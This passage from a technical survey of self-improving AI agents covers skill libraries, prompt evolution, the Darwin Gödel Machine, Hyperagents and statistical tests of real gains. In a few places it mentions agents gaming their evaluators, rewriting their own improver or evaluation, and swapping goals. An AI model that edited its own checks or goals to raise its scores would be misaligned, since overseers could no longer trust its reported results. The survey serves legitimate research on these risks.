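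The billing agent's date converter could develop in the same way. The draft that failed on the leap year might contain the line

`return year * 1000 + day_of_year(month, day)`

which doesn't pass the year to the function that counts the days. The corrected line would be

`return year * 1000 + day_of_year(year, month, day)`

with that function changed to match. The agent could then store the converter as a skill, along with a description of when to use it and the failed date as a permanent test.

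Tools also need maintenance after the agent creates them. Ren and colleagues' project page divides the work into choosing among tools, repairing them and making new ones. Some recent systems treat upkeep as a separate job. *SkillOS* (2026) trains a curator to manage skills for a separate agent that carries out the tasks, and a judge assesses whether the answers are correct.

Retiring a tool is harder than adding one, since an agent may have built other tools on it. In preparing a set of human-written skills, *SkillLearnBench* (2026) removed those that agents rarely used and whose absence didn't affect success. It also found skills that taught agents things they could already do, and skills described so poorly that agents had trouble recognising when to use them. The code of an unused tool may therefore be fine, so an agent that retires its own tools by counting uses should check the description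 first.

### Do self-written skills help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Test scripts checked whether each attempt passed. Curated skills, supplied by human contributors, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold. For three of these combinations, the paper also tested skills that the agent wrote itself. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with using no skills.

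| Agent | Pass rate without skills | With curated skills | With self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Li and colleagues examined the attempts with self-written skills and found that the agent sometimes didn't open them, that writing them took away from work on the task, and that some contained errors stated with confidence. *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier SkillsBench result in which self-written skills lowered performance by only 1.3 points on average, so the size of the loss varies between editions.

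These figures are weaker evidence about learning from experience than they seem. The agent wrote its skills in one session, then tried to use them in a new one. It had been told not to solve the task while writing them, so it had no failed test to learn from. This is like asking the billing agent for a guide to the project's dates before it has run any code.

The gain from curated skills is also probably higher than a typical user would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and took skills from the top quarter of their quality ratings. Even so, curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed an elaborate procedure when a simpler one would have worked.

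*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) also found no significant benefit from skills that models wrote with little human editing, across 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations. Other text of the same length did about as well. The skills mostly repeated what the model knew on tasks where it already scored highly, and it lacked the statistical reasoning needed for the tasks where it scored poorly. The agents had a single attempt without feedback from running their code, so this experiment doesn't test learning from experience either.

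ACE and ReasoningBank provide the better evidence for learning from experience, because their lessons come from real attempts. However, those lessons are mostly notes rather than packaged skills. Comparing the skills an agent writes after solving a problem with those a human expert writes for the same problem would settle the question, but that comparison is still missing.

### Finding the right lesson in a large collection

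A skill helps only if the agent loads it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gave agents the right skills for each task, and Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of its attempts. Adding irrelevant skills lowered this to 31%. When agents had to search 34,000 skills that didn't include the right ones, their results were close to those with no skills.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck. The two findings can be reconciled because the studies tested different things. Li and colleagues counted an attempt if the agent opened a skill supplied with the task, and their agents didn't have to search a large collection. The 49% refers to loading every relevant skill.

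Adding true but irrelevant text to a prompt can break an instruction that worked before. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a prompt worse. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a mathematics prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model began to write the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer. An ordinary irrelevant note would probably do far less harm, because GEPA had searched for a damaging combination.

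### How much to keep

Researchers disagree about how long an agent's instructions and notes should be. Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes because they can pick out what matters. Agrawal and colleagues found that higher-scoring optimisers tended to produce shorter prompts. In SkillsBench, compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length skills added 21.5, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7.

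The right length probably depends on the task. AppWorld agents need many small facts about how each application works, while Zhang and colleagues accept that brief general advice often works well on a test like HotpotQA. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the system adjust the length, and the lengths ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens across tasks.

Long notes also cost money each time the scaffold calls the model. If a task takes 40 calls, an 18,000-token memory adds 720,000 tokens of input. Companies that serve models can store the processed form of repeated text, which lowers the price. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that this cut input costs by 82.6%.

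Length also makes these updates harder for people to inspect. Anyone can read date-1, but 18,000 tokens is roughly 13,000 words, and the agent may change them after every task. Identifiers help because a programmer can look up one entry without reading the rest. ReasoningBank also stores the original attempt with the lessons drawn from it, so a person can trace strange advice to its source.

### Changing the model or the scaffold

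Text can move to a new model, which is an advantage over changes to θ, but it may lose some of its value. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3-8B, a weaker model. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* examines transfer from strong models to weak ones and reports that performance fell by 4 to 7% less with its method than with earlier ones.

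How much a skill helps also depends on the software around the model. In SkillsBench, curated skills added 18.2 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code but only 11.1 for the same model in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. A company that changes its model or scaffold should therefore retest its old lessons.

Undoing an update is easy if the lesson is stored in only one place. GEPA records which prompt each new version came from, so a developer who has kept the pool of prompts can go back to an earlier one. Deleting the note date-1 from memory is quick, but the agent may already have used it to write a converter, a second note and forty functions in the billing code, which would all remain.

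## Can an agent improve its own code, and the way it improves?

GEPA, ACE and ReasoningBank change the text that an agent reads, but the programs that write and accept those changes stay fixed. If such a program is poor at diagnosing date errors, it will be just as poor after a thousand attempts. A coding agent could in principle fix this, because the part of the scaffold that produces updates is ordinary code. But a bad edit can damage the part of the agent that would have to repair it, so the system needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep.

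### Prove it first, or undo it later

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two such rules long before language models could write programs. The stricter one belongs to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003. The machine has a utility function u, which measures how well it is doing, and it spends part of its time searching for mathematical proofs about its own code. It replaces its current program p with a new program p′ only once it has proved that

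E[u | switch to p′] > E[u | keep p and go on searching]

where E means the expected value. The rule applies to any part of the machine's software, including the utility function. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber considers whether the machine could swap its goal for a bogus one that promises easy rewards. It would first have to prove that the swap is useful according to its present goal. The machine also ignores any improvement whose value is undecidable, however large the benefit might be.

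It would be easy to prove that the billing agent's date converter returns the right number for every date this century. But the Gödel machine would need to prove that adding the converter raises the whole agent's expected utility. That depends on future tasks and on how one more tool changes the behavior of a model with billions of parameters.

The success-story algorithm, which Ren and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s, needs no proof. The agent makes a change, carries on working, and later checks whether reward has come in faster since. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v_1 to v_k be the times of the changes still in force. The condition is

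R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v_1))/(t − v_1) < … < (R(t) − R(v_k))/(t − v_k)

so the average reward since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it. If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

Suppose the billing agent completes 100 tasks in its first 100 hours and then rewrites its procedure for diagnosing errors. If it completes only 50 tasks in the next 100 hours, its average since the change is 0.5 per hour, compared with 0.75 overall, and the algorithm restores the old procedure. If it completes 120, the averages are 1.2 and 1.1, and the algorithm keeps the new procedure. But the later tasks may have been easier, which the algorithm can't detect. A harmful change also damages real work before the algorithm removes it.

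### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces proof with tests on a benchmark. The paper argues that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For instance, a tool for running tests sounds useful to any coding agent, but one designed for a particular setup may confuse the agent in another.

Their system, DGM for short, starts with a single coding agent built around a frozen model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. DGM then repeats these steps:

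1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. This model proposes one general improvement and describes it as a programmer would describe a missing feature.
3. Have the parent carry out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
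5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The last step is a very weak acceptance test. A child that scores lower than its parent still enters the archive, and its score affects only how likely it is to become a parent itself. The weight of agent i in that choice is

w_i = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n_i)

where α_i is its score between 0 and 1, and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of selection is the agent's weight divided by the sum of all weights. With three agents in the archive, the numbers might be:

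| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

B is the most likely parent although A scores higher, because A has already been chosen several times. C keeps a small chance of being chosen in case its code contains something that becomes useful later. In the main experiment, two agents in the line leading to the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later beat all their predecessors.

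Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The figures are the percentage of tasks the best agent solved, measured on the subsets used during the search.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
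| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, latest working agent is the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one poor edit made every later edit harder, and the agent made almost no progress. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make the next edits, accounts for 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 10 of the 24 on Polyglot. An editor that never changed achieved the rest by searching through many variants.

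There is more direct evidence that the agents became better editors. In the full system, 51.3% of the agents produced during the SWE-bench search could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing. The comparison isn't entirely fair because, although the systems had the same number of iterations, a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the version without self-improvement and the version without the archive each cost about $10,000.

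The successful changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace text without rewriting the rest of the file. It also learned to attempt a task several times, consider its earlier attempts, and have a model pick the best solution.

Some of these changes also helped with other models and on another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent using the same model. With o3-mini, the two agents solved 33.0% and 23.0%. On Polyglot, the SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% and the starting agent scored 14.2%.

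The agent that DGM developed on Polyglot using o3-mini transferred much less well. With the two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation too, but the gains are so small that most of the Polyglot improvements probably suited o3-mini in particular. DGM's score also fell from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The lower figure is more reliable because the search had not used most of those tasks to choose the best agent.

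### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's score measures how well it solves tasks, but a self-improving system also needs a way to predict whether the agent will produce good successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from a group that includes Schmidhuber, therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its three children solve 6, 7 and 5. Agent B solves 7 of 20, and its two children solve 9 and 10. B is the more promising parent, even though A scores higher itself, because B's clade (B and its descendants) has solved 26 of 60 tasks (43%), while A's has solved 28 of 80 (35%).

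A new agent has no descendants to count, and the first few may be unlucky. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system handles this with Thompson sampling. For each clade, it makes a random draw from a Beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates that narrows as results accumulate. In the standard version, 26 successes and 34 failures give Beta(27, 35), with most draws close to 43%. A clade with 2 successes in 5 tests gives Beta(3, 4), whose draws vary so widely that it sometimes gets the higher one. The system expands a clade with a high draw, so it mostly expands proven clades but keeps trying uncertain ones.

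*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could simulate the Gödel machine proposed in 2003. A real system can only estimate these values from a limited number of descendants, so the theorem is a reason to estimate them well, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular edit will help.

### Making the improver editable

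Let I be the improver and S the learning signal. With a fixed improver, each new scaffold is

Σ_{t+1} = I(Σ_t; S_t)

and I is the same in every round. If the improver is itself part of the scaffold, the rule becomes

Σ_{t+1} = I_t(Σ_t; S_t), where I_t is part of Σ_t

An edit in one round can now change how the agent makes edits in the next. Suppose the billing agent's improver reads only the latest error message. The agent could edit the improver to keep a list of every rejected converter and the date that exposed its fault. This wouldn't improve Monday's billing task, but it would make later converters less likely to repeat an old mistake.

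*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) uses this distinction to separate Voyager, which adds skills without changing how it learns them, from systems such as Gödel Agent that can edit the procedure for making changes. DGM lies between them. Its agents make their own edits and get better at it, but they can't change the step in which o1 chooses what to edit.

An early version of the idea, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), worked with a short improver program. The program receives a piece of code, a way of scoring it and access to a language model L, and returns better code. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can receive itself:

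I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The score û measures how much an improver helps on other tasks. Using it assumes that a program that is good at improving ordinary solutions will also be good at improving itself. STOP selects improvers by what they achieve in one round, in the hope that this will lead to better results over many rounds. Later systems improve a whole agent rather than a short program.

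*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test so far. The earlier DGM relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. That is plausible when the task is coding, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing its own code. A hyperagent is therefore a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and it can see the archive of earlier agents and their results.

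Across five runs of 80 iterations each, the hyperagents' median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, where 1 would mean every task was solved. DGM, which was designed for coding, had improved from 0.142 to 0.307. The hyperagents improved by about as much but ended slightly lower.

The other two tests went beyond ordinary coding. In one, agents had to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, they wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on test tasks after 100 iterations.

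| System | Paper decisions | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, starting meta agent makes all edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 quoted in press reports is real but misleading, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Formatting also affected the weaker systems' scores. Without an archive, the median was 0.0, but the confidence interval reached 0.560, so at least one run evidently fixed the format and then did little better than chance. Comparing the full system's 0.710 with the human-written reviewer's 0.630 gives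 a better measure of what the system learned about judging papers. The full system's advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task.

The robot results are easier to interpret. A reward based directly on height teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, which requires it to crouch first and briefly lose height. The hand-adapted DGM often never got past rewards that made it stand.

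### Does a learned improver work on a new task?

A hyperagent could do well on paper decisions because it had learned about papers or because it had learned how to improve agents. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations by moving hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They chose which agents to transfer by how much each agent's descendants had improved, giving less weight to distant descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is based on a similar idea.

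They then froze the meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best one. They did this with the whole hyperagent and with each half.

| What they transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
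| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, and all five transferred meta agents did much better than any of the starting ones. Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced no gain on the same task. This is good evidence that a system can learn a way of improving agents that works outside the field where it was learned.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the starting agent again scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. Much of the 0.62 may come from fixing that one fault, which the starting meta agent mostly failed to do in 50 attempts. For a fairer test of skill, Zhang and colleagues started with a grader that already worked, the human-written ProofAutoGrader. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was better at recognising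 partly correct solutions, which the old one tended to mark as either right or worthless. It recognised fully correct solutions slightly less often.

The meta agents learned to keep records without being told to. Their code included a tracker for every generation's score and a memory for conclusions about what had worked. In one run, generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, accepting only a quarter of them. By generation 66, accuracy had dropped to 52%, and the agent was accepting 94%. The meta agent noted in its memory that an earlier change had "over-corrected", and its next edit added explicit reasons for rejecting a paper. Notes like these, which a human engineer would also keep, would be useful for almost any task.

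### The parts that people still control

None of these systems changes the model's weights. *SIA* (2026) describes an agent that can change both the scaffold and the weights. A component called the Feedback-Agent examines the results and chooses whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the model. The model is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and training changes only a small LoRA correction. The paper claims that, to its authors' knowledge, no other system in its comparison updates both in a single loop.

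A related system, *SIA-W*, first develops the scaffold and, once that has matured, uses reinforcement learning to adapt the weights to the task. Experiments compared this with changing the scaffold alone on classifying criminal charges, speeding up programs for graphics processors and removing noise from measurements of single cells. On LawBench, the legal test, adding weight updates brought 16 percentage points more than scaffold changes alone.

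That result shows that training added something the scaffold couldn't supply, but not that the two kinds of update reinforce each other. Testing that would also require a trained model's score in the original scaffold, to see whether the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate ones. The order of the updates may also matter, because a model trained to work with one scaffold may come to rely on that scaffold's tools, and a later rewrite of the scaffold could then undo part of the gain from training.

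| System | What it can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | The language model and the score û |
| DGM | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the diagnosis step, the choice of parents, the tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | The rule for choosing which agent to expand |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations, the choice of parents |
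| SIA | The scaffold and a small correction to the weights | The base model's original weights |

Zhang and colleagues didn't let hyperagents change the evaluator, partly to stop them from raising their scores that way. They did try letting hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random selection, the hyperagents in every run rediscovered a classic method that adds a bonus for agents with few children. The average score across paper decisions and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the rule the hyperagents wrote and 0.532 with the researchers' own formula. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are not evidence that an agent will improve a component just because it can edit it.

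### Do the gains compound?

Being able to edit the improver doesn't by itself lead to accelerating progress. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds g units of ability, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total gain is

g(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

With g = 5 and r = 0.8, the total never exceeds 25. With r = 1, the agent gains 5 units every round. With r = 1.1, it gains about 286 units in 20 rounds, and the pace keeps rising. An agent with r = 0.8 does get better at improving itself, in that its later edits may be better than any the original improver could make. Its gains still shrink because the remaining improvements get harder to find faster than the agent gets better at finding them.

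DGM's results are consistent with this. Gains tapered off early when the starting agent made every edit, but continued for longer when each new agent edited itself. A better improver therefore raised r, but nothing in the experiment suggests that r went above 1.

The mathematics-grading experiments allow a closer look, because they include both frozen and editable meta agents.

| Starting point | Iterations | Meta agent | Best test score |
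|---|---|---|---|
| Starting hyperagent | 50 | Frozen | 0.0 |
| Starting hyperagent | 200 | Editable | 0.610 |
| Transferred hyperagent | 50 | Frozen | 0.630 |
| Transferred hyperagent | 200 | Editable | 0.640 |

Experience helped the system reach roughly the same score faster. The transferred hyperagents needed only 50 iterations to pass the score that the others reached in 200. But another 150 iterations, with a meta agent free to keep improving itself, raised their score by only 0.01. After 200 iterations, the two editable versions scored 0.640 and 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

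Zhang and colleagues think the higher median supports the possibility of compounding, and fairly point out that going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0 to 0.1. But they also write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

A more decisive experiment would save the meta agent at generations 0, 50, 100 and 200, then give each version the same budget and the same working task agent on an unfamiliar task. If improvement compounds, later meta agents should produce larger gains, and their advantage should keep growing. The budget should be set in money or tokens rather than iterations, since an evolved agent can use more model calls per iteration. A run of 100 iterations on papers and robots already used about 84 million tokens.

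There are at least two explanations for the levelling off. One is that a frozen model limits what any scaffold can do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes "Agent Framework Saturation" as a critical negative result for SICA, a 2025 coding agent that edits its whole codebase. In DGM's transfer results, the gain from a scaffold also depended heavily on the model. The same evolved scaffold added 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 with o3-mini. An agent that could train a better model for itself might therefore get more out of each improvement to its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues considered letting DGM rewrite its own training program but left this out because training a foundation model takes so much computing power.

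The other explanation, suggested in *Hyperagents*, is that progress may have stopped because the tasks and the evaluation never changed. The paper proposes letting the system develop new tasks and evaluators as it improves. If this is right, a lack of reliable feedback limits even an agent that can rewrite its own improver. But a system that wrote its own evaluators could also change what its score measures.

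## How can a real improvement be told from an apparent one?

Suppose the billing agent's developers try 20 rewritten scaffolds, and the best one solves 53% of their test tasks, compared with 40% for the original. A single score can't show whether the new scaffold is better or whether it scored higher by chance, used more computing time, or relies on tricks that work only on those tasks.

### The quantity to measure

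Ren and colleagues define an agent's capability after update t as its expected score on held-out tasks, which played no part in producing or choosing the update:

m_t = E[Φ(x, τ)], with x drawn from D_eval, τ from A_t(x), and b_t ≤ B_max

Here x is a task from the held-out collection D_eval, and τ is the record of the agent's attempt. The evaluator Φ scores that record, for example giving 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The average covers both the choice of tasks and the randomness of the agent. The resources used so far, b_t, must stay within the limit B_max the researchers set in advance.

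Researchers should report m_t after every update, or at least at fixed checkpoints. If successive versions score 40, 46, 53, 45 and 41, a paper that reports only the 53 leaves out that the agent had fallen to 41 by the end of the run. It is reasonable to go back to the third version, but if researchers choose it by its test score, the test becomes part of the improvement process and the 53 is no longer a score on held-out tasks.

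A budget makes scores comparable but can hide losses. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of accepted updates can raise an agent's score under a time limit while lowering its score without one. For instance, an agent might solve 10 tasks within ten minutes and 8 more within an hour. An update that lets it solve 11 within ten minutes but none after that would pass a ten-minute test, even though the total falls from 18 to 11. The paper recommends a small fixed budget for routine checks and an occasional test with a larger one.

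### The luck of the best variant

Choosing the best of many variants inflates its score even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose all 20 scaffolds truly solve 40% of tasks, and the developers test each on 50 tasks. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in one score, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best scaffold should score about 40 + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 53%. The apparent gain of 13 points is pure luck. With 200 tasks per scaffold, the standard error halves and the expected excess falls to about 6.5 points.

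This calculation assumes that the errors in the 20 scores are independent. But the scaffolds usually share a model and a set of test tasks, so a hard task tends to lower all their scores together. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the best one exceeds the average by about 9 points instead of 13. The shared error also affects the original scaffold, so it largely cancels out when the developers compare the best scaffold with the original on the same tasks.

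A fresh test set removes the bias. If the developers test only the winner on 50 new tasks, its expected score is 40%, because its luck on the old tasks does not affect its score on the new ones. The standard error is still 6.9 points, so a single result could be 33% or 47%, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The bias returns if the developers then test ten more scaffolds on the same 50 tasks and report the best score.

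### Reusing one test for hundreds of decisions

A self-improving agent may face hundreds of accept-or-reject decisions, and good test tasks are expensive. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways useless updates get accepted. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones. Testing in many rounds gives useless updates more opportunities to pass by chance. And when earlier results on a test shape later candidates, those candidates gradually adapt to its particular tasks. Standard statistical corrections handle the first two problems but not the third.

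Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether it has accepted an update, and withholds all scores. It compares the candidate with the current agent on the same tasks and looks only at those where the results differ. Suppose the billing agent solves 60 of 100 tasks before an update and 63 after it, because it gained 10 and lost 7. If the update made no real difference, each of the 17 changed results would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of at least 10 gains would be

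P(Bin(17, ½) ≥ 10) ≈ 0.31

so these results are weak evidence of improvement.

REUSE then sets a much stricter limit than the usual 5%. With K candidates per round, and p updates accepted before round t, each comparison may use an error probability of at most

δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

where α is the permitted chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. The last two factors in the denominator count all the sequences of earlier decisions that could have led to this comparison, multiplied by the K candidates it might involve. In the first round with eight candidates and α = 0.05, δ is about 0.0016. Even 14 gains and 3 losses, which have a probability of 0.006 under pure chance, would not be enough.

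In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a small language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest cover. Each of the 30 runs had 200 rounds and reused one set of 2,000 test examples. Another 50,000 examples, which no method could use, showed whether each accepted change had really helped. When the system accepted the candidate with the largest measured gain, 75 of roughly 390 accepted changes didn't help. Under the worst rule, which was modelled on population-based search, 20.7% of accepted changes didn't help. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all of which helped.

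However, the final programs were equally good. The simple rule improved accuracy by 7.04 points, and REUSE improved it by 7.02. The false updates probably did little harm because most were close to neutral. False updates matter more if each update adds text to the agent's input or needs a security review, or if researchers want to know which changes worked.

REUSE would be hard to use with the small test sets common in agent research. Suppose two versions of an agent get different results on 30% of tasks. According to Sun and colleagues' approximate formula, the smallest improvement REUSE could reliably detect in the first round would be about 5 points with 2,000 tasks and about 29 points with 50 tasks. This minimum increases in later rounds.

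### Would more attempts have done as well?

Improving an agent takes many model calls, and the original agent might have solved more tasks by using those calls to try each task several times. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own attempts, did worse than repeated sampling when each used the same number of tokens, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

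Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for agents that rewrite their scaffolds, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They allowed each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent carries out by typing commands. Parallel sampling made five separate attempts with the original scaffold, while sequential refinement let each attempt build on the previous one. Harness evolution revised one scaffold for all tasks, and harness scaling revised a separate scaffold for each task. The figures are average percentages of tasks solved with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

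| Method | No unit tests available, final answer | Unit tests available, success in any attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, the model had to judge its own work, and harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the scaffold alone. With tests, harness evolution solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, but repeated attempts would have raised that score even if the scaffold had never improved. A single attempt with the evolved scaffold solved 69.7%, only about two points more than with the original. Wang and colleagues compare this 69.7% with the 82.0% for parallel sampling, but that comparison is less equal because parallel sampling used the tests to pick the best of five attempts.

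An equal-budget comparison can also understate the benefit of learning, because a better scaffold remains useful after the search ends. Suppose finding one takes as much compute as 500 attempts, and it then does in one attempt what the original does in two. After 500 tasks, it has saved as much compute as the search used. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore separates the budget for using an agent from the budget for improving it, which includes searching for and validating changes. The improvement budget can be large. In the hyperagent experiments of Zhang and colleagues, 100 iterations used about 33 million tokens on self-modification, not counting evaluation.

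This defence works only if the gain carries over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, using 10 others to choose among them, and testing the chosen scaffolds on the remaining 34. The average score stayed at 63.2%. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The result is discouraging, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement, since one task is worth almost three points in a single run. The search also had a budget of only five iterations, far below the 80 in the DGM experiments.

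Rewriting the scaffold did help in unfamiliar games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. On five longer strategy and simulation games, Opus 4.8 gained about 6 points and GPT-5.4 about 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the games left more room for improvement and gave more detailed feedback than Terminal-Bench. Each agent adapted to one game at a time, so the results show that it learned something useful for that game, but not that it would do better at the next one.

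### Learning one thing and losing another

In the billing example, the score rose from 60 to 63 even though the agent could no longer solve seven tasks it had solved before. If those seven include every invoice in a foreign currency, some users will find the new version much worse. Ren and colleagues recommend retesting previously solved tasks and reporting how many the agent now fails.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three self-improvement methods on agents that faced several kinds of task in sequence. ReasoningBank retrieves notes from similar tasks, GEPA rewrites a prompt, and Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory, skills and control code. All three used Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed parameters. Each agent practised on 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of the next, without being told when the kind changed. After each block of 50, the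 researchers tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the sequence.

For each kind of task k, they compared three scores: B, before any learning; A_k, just after practice on that kind; and A_T, at the end of the sequence. Then

plasticity = A_k − B, and forgetting = max(0, A_k − A_T)

They also measured interference, which is how much practice on other tasks lowered the agent's score on a kind of task it hadn't yet practised. The table gives averages over four sequences, in percentage points.

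| Method | Gain just after practice | Interference plus forgetting | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

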